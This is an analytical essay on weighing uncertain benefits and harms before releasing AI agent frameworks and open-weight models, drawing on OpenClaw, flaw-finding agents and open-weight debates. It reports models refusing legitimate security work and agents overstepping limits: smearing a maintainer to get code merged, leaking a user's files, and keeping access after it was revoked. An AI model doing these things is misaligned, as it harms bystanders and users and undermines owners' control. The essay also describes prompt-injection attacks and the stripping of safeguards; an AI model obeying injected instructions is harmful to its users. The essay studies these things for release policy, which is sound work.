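# How to weigh speculative benefits against speculative harms when deciding to release an agent capability

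## What is a release decision, and when is a benefit or harm speculative?

A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use an AI system, in what form and under what conditions. Developers usually decide before anyone has seen what the system does when other people use it, so the expected benefits and feared harms both rest largely on argument. People who disagree about a release therefore often disagree about the burden of proof, meaning which side must supply evidence and loses if nobody does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a similar problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". A government may write useless rules if it acts before strong evidence exists, but may allow serious harm if it waits. Biologists face a similar problem in gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as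 easier transmission.

### A team with a flaw-finding agent

Suppose a team of five programmers has built an AI agent that finds and repairs flaws in software. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer) or an email account. This one downloads the source code of a widely used program, looks for places where the program might mishandle its input, writes an input meant to cause a crash, and runs the program on it. If the program crashes, the agent writes a repair, rebuilds the program and checks that the same input no longer crashes it. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven teams built systems of this type for a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

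The agent confirms a flaw by triggering it. Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* that Google's repair agent CodeMender builds and runs exploits (working attacks on a flaw) in isolated test environments to check that the flaw is real. Anyone who removes the repair step has much of a tool for breaking in, so the agent is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes.

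It has two parts. One is a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. The team started from an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and trained it a little further on examples of past flaws. (Open-weight models are usually not fully open source, because most of their developers keep back the training data and code.) The other part is the agent framework, also called a harness or scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions so that it can act as an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the simplest framework as a loop in which the software sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result and starts again.

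An agent capability is something an agent can do, such as operating a computer or finding software flaws. It may come from the model, the framework or both, so a new framework can add capability to a model that has been public for months. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 63 hard command-line tasks in different frameworks. With the same weights, it solved 11.1% of the tasks in two frameworks and 28.6% in another. Some of the gap came from error handling. One framework stops a run after repeated identical mistakes, and Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the required text, which ended 48 of its runs.

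The effect of a framework varies a lot with the task. On 642 coding tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of framework explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model. The choice of framework mostly changed the cost. A team that wants to know what its framework adds on a task has to measure it on that task.

*Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a close real counterpart for flaw-finding. The study used a public model of about four billion parameters, small enough to run on a gaming PC. On its own, the model could barely tell vulnerable code from the repaired version, scoring 0.56 where guessing scores 0.5. The study therefore used a framework that chose which projects to search and picked out suspicious passages, leaving the model only to rank them. The search covered more than 4,000 projects and led to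 187 confirmed flaws. The framework probably contributed most to this result, since the model's ranking did only 1.3 to 1.4 times as well as random order on publicly known flaws. Stronger coding agents also helped check the candidates.

### The options between secrecy and publication

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access between the two ends. The team with the flaw-finding agent has roughly these options:

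| Option | What outsiders get | What the team can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, or only reports of flaws | Everything, unless someone steals or leaks the system |
| Vetted partners | Use of the agent by organisations the team has checked | Access, but not what partners have already learned |
| Monitored service | Use of the agent on the team's servers, where the team can log and block requests | Access, but not flaws that users have already found |
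| Staged release | Access for a few users first, then for more as evidence comes in | Access, until a stage hands out code or weights |
| Open code | The framework, to run and change | Nothing; the team can only publish corrections |
| Open weights | The further-trained model, to run and change | Nothing, and users can also remove its safeguards |

Staged release differs somewhat from the other options on this list because it moves through them in sequence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the company offered its own flaw-finding agent to private testers in October 2025 and to business and education customers in March 2026. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the Chinese developer Z.AI first had vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then widened access, and finally published the weights. Tse and colleagues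 call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back.

Hosted access, by contrast, can end within hours. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both down for all users, Newsday reported. The government lifted its restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Released weights can't be withdrawn this way. Sites that host them can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that determined people can still get the model from anyone who kept a copy.

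Releasing code openly is just as irreversible, though its reach is harder to foresee. All seven contest teams published their systems, but more than half a year later hardly anyone else could run them, because each depended on a cloud environment that no longer existed. Chin and colleagues then adapted the winning system to run without that environment and found ten previously unknown bugs with it. A release that looks harmless because it is hard to use may stop being harmless once someone else makes it usable.

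Developers can also publish a description of a system without releasing the system itself. De Wachter and colleagues published their design but withheld the framework's code, the lists of suspected flaws and the inputs that trigger them. They cannot take back the design, but readers who want to use the system have to rebuild it themselves.

### Four meanings of "speculative"

A release decision should weigh marginal benefit against marginal risk. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it. Marginal benefit is the good a release adds to what a safer or already available alternative would provide. Claims about either are usually speculative. A claim about a future benefit or harm is speculative if it rests on a model, an analogy or an argument because nobody has observed the outcome.

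People call a claim speculative for at least four reasons: the outcome is improbable, it has no precedent, it lies at the end of a long causal chain, or it depends on a mechanism nobody has measured. These can occur together, but none implies the others.

Low probability is the weakest reason to call a benefit or harm speculative, since an outcome can be improbable and well understood. De Wachter and colleagues rated 12 of their findings critical, so the chance that a similar search finds a critical flaw in any one project is at most about 0.3%. That benefit is unlikely for any one maintainer (someone who looks after a piece of open-source software), but the estimate is based on a count. For a harm, suppose that one downloader in 100,000 would use the agent to attack a hospital. With 200,000 downloads, the expected number of such attackers is two. This claim is speculative because the figure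 of one in 100,000 is invented, not because it is small.

An outcome without precedent is one that has never happened in any comparable form. For example, an agent might clear every program in a major operating system of a whole class of flaws, which would be a very large benefit, or attackers might use its findings to shut down the electricity grids of several countries at once. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observed that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. That warning goes slightly too far, because a clean record is some evidence of safety, though weak evidence when the record is short. If ten comparable releases have passed without a catastrophe, a true rate of 26% per release still fits the record at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.74 multiplied by itself ten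 times is about 0.05. The evidence is weaker still when each model is more capable than the last, because the releases aren't really comparable. Similarly, the fact that nobody has yet cleared a whole operating system of a class of flaws tells us little about whether an agent could.

Long causal chains raise a different difficulty, because every link has to hold. If an outcome needs *n* steps, its probability is

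P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Five steps at 80% each give about 33%. Take the claimed benefit that publishing the agent will reduce break-ins. Maintainers have to run it, someone has to confirm what it finds, someone has to write and test the repair, and users have to install the new version. Some of these links are narrow. Anthropic's models turned up more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months, and people managed to review about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The claimed harm that criminals will steal more money has a chain too: a criminal has to get the agent running, find a flaw that outsiders can reach, turn a crash into a break-in and do all this before the victim installs a repair.

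Multiplying the chances of each step can mislead. Anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by splitting the story into more steps and guessing a modest chance for each. There may also be several routes to the same outcome. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%.

In the remaining case, nobody has measured the mechanism, although somebody could. The mechanism may be short, familiar and quite probable. For example, a cheap search stage might lower the total cost of finding a flaw, which would benefit maintainers with little money. De Wachter and colleagues call this a hypothesis that their work "motivates but does not test", because they recorded neither the spending on stronger models nor the reviewers' time. The corresponding harm is that the agent might let a person with little training break into systems they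 couldn't break into before. Researchers call this kind of effect uplift, the measured improvement in a person's performance at a task when they have the AI system, compared with people who lack it. The team could test for it by giving two groups the same practice targets and giving only one group the agent. Until someone runs such a trial, the size of the uplift is a guess. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what people can do using existing tools.

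### Claims that are only unquantified or disputed

Some claims lack a number without being speculative. Chin and colleagues write that the curl project, which maintains a program for moving data over the internet, stopped offering rewards for reported flaws after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. That harm has already happened, even if no one ever counts the hours the reviewers spent.

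Putting a number on a claim does not make it less speculative. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, and suggest that open-weight models may have similar effects. The figure is fairly precise, but extending it from software to models relies on an analogy, and they acknowledge that direct studies are scarce.

Disputed claims are different from speculative ones. Maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, criticised Google for reporting valid flaws without supplying repairs. They disagreed over who should fix the flaws, which more data about the flaws would not have settled. Li and colleagues and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* report contrasting results on agent frameworks, but these results are not speculative either, because both are measurements, taken on different tasks.

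### Who gains and who bears the risk

The team gains early, through reputation, customers and perhaps investment. Security staff with the time and computers to run the agent also gain, as do attackers. Maintainers receive useful reports and a lot of unpaid work. Most of the people at risk, such as patients of a hospital that runs old software or customers of a firm with no security staff, will never hear of the release. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into working exploits, shortening the time between disclosure and attack. If he is right, those who update slowest face most of the danger.

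Benefits also reach strangers. Everyone who installs a repaired program is safer, and almost none of them pay the team for it. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers bear only part of the harm their risks could cause, and that work on society's defences attracts too little investment because its benefits are spread so widely. A developer that considers only its own interests will therefore undercount both benefits and harms.

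The release option also changes who is in each group. Vetted access favours the organisations a company selects. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave such defenders a less restricted model when its general models were frequently refusing requests from many in the field. De Wachter and colleagues designed their system for defenders who have a few desktop machines and no access to models reserved for vetted users. Open code and open weights would be available to those defenders and to anyone else who wants them.

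## How have open agent frameworks been justified?

OpenClaw, which the developer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025 as a weekend project, has the fullest public record of any open framework release. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The user connects it to a language model and gives it access to files, email, a calendar or a browser. Steinberger did not train a model for it, so any new capability it offered came from the framework.

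According to *Agents Unleashed*, a central program called the gateway connects the model to the user's apps. Text files hold a description of the user, the agent's rules and a schedule for checking each app, and the agent can edit these files. Further abilities come from "skills", small packages of instructions and scripts that users share through a public directory called ClawHub.

### From weekend project to foundation

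The project quickly became popular in late January 2026, after a post on the technology forum Hacker News. In *Introducing OpenClaw*, Steinberger reported 2 million visitors in one week and more than 100,000 stars, which are user bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub. In mid-February he joined OpenAI and announced that an independent foundation would take over OpenClaw.

His stated reasons for building it were mostly personal. In a post reprinted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that his goal had been "to have fun and inspire people". Fortune (2026) reported that he kept going because the agents solved problems he had never programmed them for, such as transcribing voice messages, even though the server was losing him up to $10,000 a month. These reasons explain why he built it, but they don't settle whether to release it to everyone.

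Control over personal data is a better argument for release. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger contrasted an agent that keeps its owner's information under local control with hosted services that receive broad access to accounts such as Gmail. This is a proper claim of marginal benefit, because Steinberger names the alternative and what OpenClaw adds to it. But the claim holds only in part, because a user who connects OpenClaw to a hosted model sends that model's provider whatever the agent reads. Keeping all the data local requires a local model, which is usually small. OpenClaw warns users about small models because many have little training against manipulation, so the users who gain the most privacy may also have the agents that are easiest to manipulate.

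Steinberger was fairly clear about who OpenClaw did not suit. MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* quotes his wish that it keep serving "thinkers, hackers" and anyone else who wants to keep hold of their own data. His next project was an agent "that even my mum can use", which he wrote would need much more thought about safety. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a later post on OpenClaw's blog, he wrote that the design assumes one trusted person per agent. Anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also gives them access to its tools.

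A limit of this sort is only advice when the code is open. When people without technical skills began installing OpenClaw, Steinberger remarked that "the cat's out of the bag", according to flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, a hostile account of a three-hour interview. By mid-2026 he had widened the audience himself. The foundation's launch announcement on OpenClaw's site, which he co-signed, promised personal AI for everyone and celebrated users who had never written a line of code. The earlier defence, that OpenClaw was for people who knew what they were doing, no longer applied to many of its users.

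### Benefits observed and benefits predicted

The best-documented benefits are use and contributions. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that the project had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (copies of the code made to modify it) by 26 August 2026. Version 2.0 came out at the end of that month, and OpenClaw counted 933 contributors to it, 569 of them new to the project. Vincent Koc, its chief architect, told GitHub that many of the accepted first contributions came from non-developers who needed something fixed or added.

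Contributions are decent evidence that some people valued the software, since they put work into it, and stars indicate interest. Neither shows how much time users saved or what they would have used instead. The foundation also reported 4.5 million new "claws", its word for agents, every week, but this figure does not show how many were still running a week later. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reported that enthusiasm had cooled substantially since a peak in March.

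Other benefits were only predicted, or were reported without a published measurement. In its announcement, the foundation said industrial users of NVIDIA's version had cut chip verification from weeks to hours, but it gave no comparison that an outsider could check. It also described a new University of Michigan institute intended to apply agents to scientific discovery.

One predicted benefit came from a critic, Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer. On 12 February, he told Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, that it was good for OpenClaw to appear among hobbyists first, because everyone would learn a lot before companies tried it. In a post with figures up to 30 April, Steinberger wrote that companies were already running it in production, which left about eleven weeks for hobbyists to supply those lessons.

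### Flaws shown and damage recorded

Shea-Blymyer also told Goldman that such systems become more fun and more dangerous as people give them more access. Many of the warnings concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page that it will read. Steinberger accepts much of this. In his talk he said the risk comes from combining private data, untrusted content and the ability to send messages out, and argued that any powerful agent has all three.

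Much of what researchers published in early 2026 showed what could go wrong. Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, recounts how the researcher Matvey Kukuy emailed an OpenClaw agent a hidden instruction, which it followed immediately. Researchers at DepthFirst found that a malicious web page could take control of a visitor's OpenClaw installation. The project released a fix in late January, and the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* recorded no confirmed widespread exploitation. SecurityWeek reported that the internet-scanning company Censys counted 21,639 installations exposed to the public internet on 31 January, though some of them may never have been broken into.

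Actual damage was more scattered. *Agents Unleashed* reported unexpected bills, leaked credentials and security breaches among early users, along with skills written to steal data. Business Today (2026) described a mishap from the project's own documentation in which a user casually asked for a list of files and the agent posted the whole directory structure into a group chat. Bystanders were also affected. In February the programmer Simon Willison wrote about an agent that had publicly attacked a volunteer maintainer's reputation to get its code accepted. He asked people running OpenClaw or similar agents not to allow this.

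Scammers also launched a cryptocurrency under the project's original name. Binns writes that its market value reached $16 million before it collapsed and investors lost their money. The scam required only a famous name, so it isn't evidence about the agent capability, though people sometimes list it among OpenClaw's harms.

The kinds of harm that people feared did occur, but nobody seems to have counted such incidents systematically, and calculating a rate would also require a count of active users. How often most of the benefits occurred is also unknown.

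### The claim that openness made OpenClaw safer

Steinberger's main defence since then has been that publishing the code made OpenClaw safer. This is true only if outsiders find flaws because they can read the code, the maintainers fix them before attackers do much damage, and users install the fixes.

His evidence is the security reports the project received. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, it received 1,309 advisories, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of 109 reports labelled critical, only 14 were valid enough to publish. He also wrote that new reports had dropped significantly as the software improved.

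These figures show that outsiders found hundreds of real problems, but they are weaker evidence that users became safer. The maintainers decide which reports are invalid, using their own document on what OpenClaw is supposed to do, so behaviour they expect isn't counted even if it hurts somebody. The agent that posted a user's files into a group chat may have had no flaw by this standard. Reports fell after public interest peaked in March, so the fall might reflect fewer flaws or fewer people looking.

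In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger fairly objects that they had turned off the safeguards and given the agents broad access to the machine, and that the headlines left this out. A test like that shows what an unprotected agent can do, but learning what risks ordinary users face would require testing the settings they have.

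An outside audit is better evidence than the flow of reports, because the auditors choose where to look. A 2026 audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own account. In some cases an agent partway through a long task could keep access that its owner had revoked. The project fixed everything it could act on. The audit came through a programme of OpenAI, which employs Steinberger and gives money to the foundation. There was no earlier audit of the same kind to compare it with.

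The claim's main weakness is the lack of a comparison. It would look wrong if similar closed frameworks had repaired serious flaws as fast with fewer users harmed, or if a second audit a year later found just as many severe problems. Publication was also not the only factor, since NVIDIA, Microsoft, Tencent and others contributed engineers, money or tools once the project was popular. An unpopular open framework would get much less of this help.

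Safer options also do little for people who never turn them on. Franzen concluded that version 2.0 could isolate agents well but did not always do so by default. Steinberger told GitHub that it was hard to balance convenience against a safe enough default, and users had complained when the project tightened restrictions. By late November, OpenClaw's blog listed an edition for sensitive environments and a Microsoft product built on the framework. Warnings continued, with Perry (2026) calling OpenClaw both very useful and a major security challenge in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*.

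### Releasing while models are weak

Anthropic gave a more deliberate justification in October 2024, when it let developers use a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. In *Developing a computer use model*, the company argued that it was probably better to introduce this capability while its models needed only modest safeguards, because developers could then start on the safety problems before the stakes were high. If the company waited, computer use might first appear in a model that was already dangerous.

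The argument depends on three assumptions: a weak agent does little harm, its problems resemble those of a stronger one, and somebody will use the time to solve them. Anthropic had good evidence for the first, since Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which people usually score 70–75%. The other two were forecasts, which would have been wrong if strong agents had turned out to have new kinds of problems, or if they had arrived before anyone had solved the old ones.

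The result so far is mixed. Anthropic warned about prompt injection in 2024, and the attack still worked on OpenClaw agents fifteen months later. So at least some of the problems carried over from weak agents to strong ones, as Anthropic expected, but that was not enough time to solve them. Steinberger says stronger models now handle a suspicious email or web page better when the framework labels it as untrusted, though an attacker who can keep trying may still get through.

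His own security advice is the opposite of what Anthropic's argument implies. He tells users to choose the strongest models because cheap ones are easy to trick. Both positions can be right because they concern different harms. A weak model is less useful to someone who wants to do damage, but it is also easier for a stranger to fool. The critic at flyingpenguin adds that users who trust a clever model will give it more access and check its work less, which could cancel the security gain from using a stronger model. This is plausible but untested, and comparing the permissions people grant to different models would test it.

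Early release is also a weaker argument for open frameworks than for hosted services, as AutoGPT, an early open framework, shows. Toran Bruce Richards published it in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. AutoGPT prompted the model to break a goal into steps, carried them out and fed back the results. It became hugely popular but did not work very well, often getting stuck in loops. When somebody gave it the goal of destroying humanity, it ran some web searches and posted on Twitter.

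That release was safe largely because the model was unreliable, and that kind of safety does not last. An open framework that works with any model gains the abilities of every later model its users connect to it, without anyone making a new release decision. Anthropic could withdraw computer use or add safeguards whenever a new model changed the risk, but the developer of an open framework has to judge how risky it will be with models that do not exist yet.

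### Arming defenders

The teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for flaw-finding systems, published their work so that defenders could use it. DARPA wanted the systems to protect the open-source software that hospitals, utilities and much else depend on. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of 70 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

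The contest results are good evidence that the systems worked, and they were available before most outsiders had used the systems. The case for publishing the systems also requires that defenders can run them, that defenders gain more than attackers do, and that a narrower release would serve defenders much less well. The first condition was not met for a while, because hardly anyone outside the teams could get the published systems to run. Attackers presumably had the same trouble, so both the benefit and the risk of the release were much smaller at first than readers of the contest results would have guessed.

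A simple forecast at the time of publication would have helped, for example that within six months fifty outside projects would each run one of the systems and repair at least one flaw. If that had not happened, the case for publication would have been weaker, however well the systems did in the contest.

In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng (2026) also argues that openness helps defenders, concluding that open models and open frameworks both lead to more secure software. He describes a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent that he and Rohit Prsad had released the week before. The team first used Anthropic's Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, but one stopped early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. They finished the review with OpenWorker itself, running the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Hugging Face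 had likewise turned to GLM 5.2 after an OpenAI system accidentally attacked the company.

The story supports the first half of that conclusion much better than the second. Fable 5's safeguards flagged the request, and an open framework calling the same model would probably have been refused too. The team completed its review by switching models. An open framework makes switching easy, which has some value, but the story doesn't show that a closed framework able to run Kimi K3 would have done worse. Ng also doesn't say how many flaws the review found. The argument for open frameworks would be much weaker if teams using open and closed frameworks with the same model found and repaired about the same number of flaws.

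Defenders can also get help without an open release. OpenAI and Trail of Bits paired security engineers with the maintainers of open-source projects and gave them models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that in its first week the programme found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects. Maintainers were already struggling to separate real flaws from false alarms. The engineers did some of that sorting for them, whereas a published framework would have given them more findings without anyone to check them.

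Nineteen projects is a tiny share of the world's open-source software. A new project like OpenWorker could wait a long time for such help, and Ng says security officers have also complained to him about refusals. The marginal benefit of an open flaw-finding framework therefore goes mainly to defenders whom no programme reaches. A developer who relies on this argument should be able to say roughly how many of these defenders there are and whether they have the time and skill to use the tool.

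### The models are already public

Some defenders of open frameworks argue that publishing one changes little because the models are already available. The simplest framework is a short loop, so anyone with access to a model could write one. OpenClaw fits this description fairly well, since it runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Chinese developers, and Steinberger needed no special access to build the first version. Binns makes the related point that power grids and trading firms have used automation for decades, but the range of tasks one system can handle is new.

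The argument that the model is already public depends on how much the framework adds to the model's abilities, which varies a lot with the task. Developers can measure this by running the model on the worrying tasks with both the new framework and a basic loop that anyone could write. A small difference would support publication. If the new framework did far better, the model's public availability would be a weak justification for releasing the framework.

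This argument is in some tension with the claims people make for OpenClaw's benefits. MacStories credits Steinberger's project as the first software to put agents to practical use, after more than a year of talk in the AI world. If that is true, the framework added a great deal to models that were already public. A developer who claims that a framework transforms what ordinary people can do can't easily also claim that it has no effect on how much harm they can do.

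The two claims are compatible if the benefits and harms come from different features. Messaging and memory might make an agent much more convenient without making it any better at attacking other people's systems. This argument answers the fear that OpenClaw would help skilled criminals fairly well, but it doesn't address the harm to OpenClaw's own users, whose files and credentials leaked because the agent had the access that made it convenient. Their risk should be compared with the risk of using the same model as an ordinary chatbot, which cannot post a list of their files anywhere.

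### Publishing the evaluation and withholding the agent

Some people concerned with AI safety have proposed that developers of the most capable agents publish the evaluation they used (the tasks, test environment and scoring software) but keep the agent private. AI companies could run the evaluation on their own models, and other researchers could build new tests from it or use it to train agents that refuse dangerous requests. Supporters expect this to preserve most of the benefit of releasing the agent without making everyone else's agents more capable.

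They offer this as an argument, not a measured result. It assumes that the main value of the release is knowledge, that outsiders can get that knowledge without the agent, and that the evaluation itself gives little help to people building more capable agents. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. For instance, an automatically scored set of flaw-finding tasks can also be used to train a flaw-finding model.

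The second assumption is the easiest to check. Suppose a company tests its model on the published tasks with a mediocre framework. Based on the results of Li and colleagues, it might conclude that the model can solve one task in nine when a better framework would let it solve more than one in four. It would then underestimate the danger the evaluation was meant to reveal. Before deciding whether to release its agent, the developer could ask a few outside groups to run the evaluation with their own frameworks. If their scores came close to the private agent's, outsiders would not need the agent to learn what the model can do.

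The proposal suits an agent that researchers built to demonstrate a capability. The team with the flaw-finding agent could publish its test programs and scores, and other developers would learn how dangerous their models had become, but a maintainer with no budget would still have no tool for finding flaws. Withholding OpenClaw would have lost nearly all of its benefit, because people wanted it to clear their inboxes. It would also have reduced outside scrutiny. *Agents of Chaos* could report attacks on OpenClaw under conditions its researchers chose, and Steinberger could dispute those conditions in detail, because both sides had the software.

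## How have open-weight model releases been justified?

An open framework usually runs on other companies' models, and those companies can still refuse a request or close an account. Publishing a model's weights removes that last point of control, so it needs a stronger justification. In a framework that Z.AI developed with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, Tse and colleagues group the usual claims into four benefits: outside scrutiny, easier research, wider adoption and the dispersal of power. Each counts as a marginal benefit only to the extent that monitored access would not provide it.

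### Outside scrutiny

People who have the weights can check a developer's claims without asking permission. They can also train the model further, as an attacker would, to strip out its safeguards and measure what it can then do. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger and colleagues, distinguishes simple bugs, such as a leak of user data, from complex safety problems that may appear only after someone modifies the model or connects it to other software. Open weights help much more with these complex problems than with simple bugs.

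This is the argument Steinberger made for OpenClaw's code, applied to models. Seger and colleagues draw on an analysis by Shevlane and Dafoe of when publication helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends on how likely each side was to get the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether a good fix exists and how easily the fix reaches users. These factors favour publishing ordinary software, because a patch usually removes the flaw and automatic updates install it. The case for publishing models is weaker, because developers often cannot remove a fault completely and cannot make anyone who has downloaded the weights adopt a corrected version. Some users won't want the new version, because a safety update often removes a capability. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing more capable models would tend to favour attackers.

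Developers can get much of this scrutiny without publishing the weights. They can give vetted auditors the weights under contract or a research interface that allows further training, or they can pay the public to report problems. OpenAI ran a small reward programme for ChatGPT that drew more than 1,500 submissions, but the company saw few problems that its own testers had missed. This is only weak evidence against the value of having many people examine a model, since participants could talk to ChatGPT but couldn't inspect its internals.

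A better argument for open weights is that they allow independent scrutiny. A company that picks its auditors can pick friendly ones and limit what they look for. Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body should decide who gets access. Open weights would add fairly little scrutiny if such a body existed, but they add quite a lot without one.

### Research

Different kinds of research need different levels of access to a model. According to Seger and colleagues, measuring a model's behaviour often requires only sending it prompts. Alignment research, which tries to make models follow people's intentions and values, typically requires training the model further, which a hosted service can allow. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, needs nearly full access because researchers have to read and change the parameters.

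Hosted access has also frustrated researchers for reasons that had little to do with weights. One study from before 2024 left out a comparison between two OpenAI model families because the researchers couldn't tell whether training to follow instructions was the only difference between them. OpenAI could have solved this by publishing a description of the models.

The best evidence for the research benefit is what researchers have found. Tse and colleagues describe tests of "unlearning", methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Researchers recovered the knowledge by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples, or by editing its internal activity, which requires the weights. Other teams found that leaving hazardous material out of the training data held up far better against tampering and did not hurt performance on unrelated tasks. These results are important,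 but much of their value lies in making open weights safer, so a developer can't count all of it as a reason to release weights.

The benefit of one more release is also smaller than the benefit of having open models at all. Researchers can already download many models, so a new one helps them only if they can learn something from it that they couldn't learn from the others. They may learn a lot from a model with abilities that no earlier public model had. Even then, they need computers large enough to run it, and Seger and colleagues noted in 2023 that safety researchers outside the companies sometimes lacked them. A developer can instead give selected research institutions access to a model, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2.

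### Wider adoption

With open weights, a hospital or a small company can start from a finished model instead of paying to train one. It can run the model on its own machines when its data must stay on site, and train it further for a language or a job that the original developer ignored. Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) adds that organisations can save money by running small specialised models for routine work and paying for the most advanced ones only when a problem needs them. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by early August.

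There is little evidence that this has made people better off. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, admit that "comprehensive evidence" of what advanced open-weight models contribute to the economy and society "remains limited". They instead cite related figures, including the estimate for open-source software described earlier, a study that attributes €65–95 billion of the EU's annual GDP to open science, and a count of nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before.

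Neither figure supports the claim very directly. Open science covers far more than AI models, and the GitHub count measures activity rather than benefit. An open project may also run on a paid closed model. The evidence lacks a comparison of similar users, some with an open-weight model and others with the cheapest hosted model that could do the same job. A developer could run a small version of this comparison before release by giving half of a group of hospitals the weights and the other half a hosted service at the same price.

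After the accidental attack on Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing models, the company turned to open models only when closed ones refused, on security grounds, to analyse the attack logs, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Vetted access to closed models might also have worked, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack. A large technology company could plan for that, but a school or town council probably wouldn't.

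People can also benefit from a model they never use. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery model that could also design poisons. A laboratory could run it under tight control and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. A developer could help hospitals that hold private data by licensing the weights to those it has checked. Open weights matter most to users whom no developer would check or serve, including small organisations and people in countries that hosted services exclude.

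### Dispersal of power

Some people have political reasons for wanting a model that nobody else controls. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident planning a protest. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her questions, her government can demand them and a spy can steal them. She may also lack a bank card that the company accepts. With open weights, she can run the assistant on her own laptop. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has helped dozens of activists use AI assistants. The article lists software that activists have made with agents, including tools for organising protests more securely, but does not make clear how much of this they did with local models. Gladstein concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents activists need.

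The argument also applies in democracies. If a few companies control the strongest models, they decide who may use them and for what, and a government can control everyone's access by pressuring those companies. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 had roughly this effect. No order could have had the same effect on a model whose weights were already public.

Nobody can measure this benefit the way they measure a productivity gain, because much of it consists of preventing abuses. A company may keep its prices low and its rules reasonable because customers could switch to an open model, even if few ever do, and usage figures would not capture that effect. The benefit may also be largest in a political emergency, which may never come. Independent courts have a similar kind of value, and few people would decide whether a country should have them by estimating their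 effect on GDP.

Dispersing power is probably the strongest reason to release model weights, even though it has the least data behind it. Developers can often support scrutiny, research and adoption nearly as well, and at lower risk, without releasing the weights. But monitored access is a poor way to disperse power, because the company that does the monitoring keeps the power that worries people.

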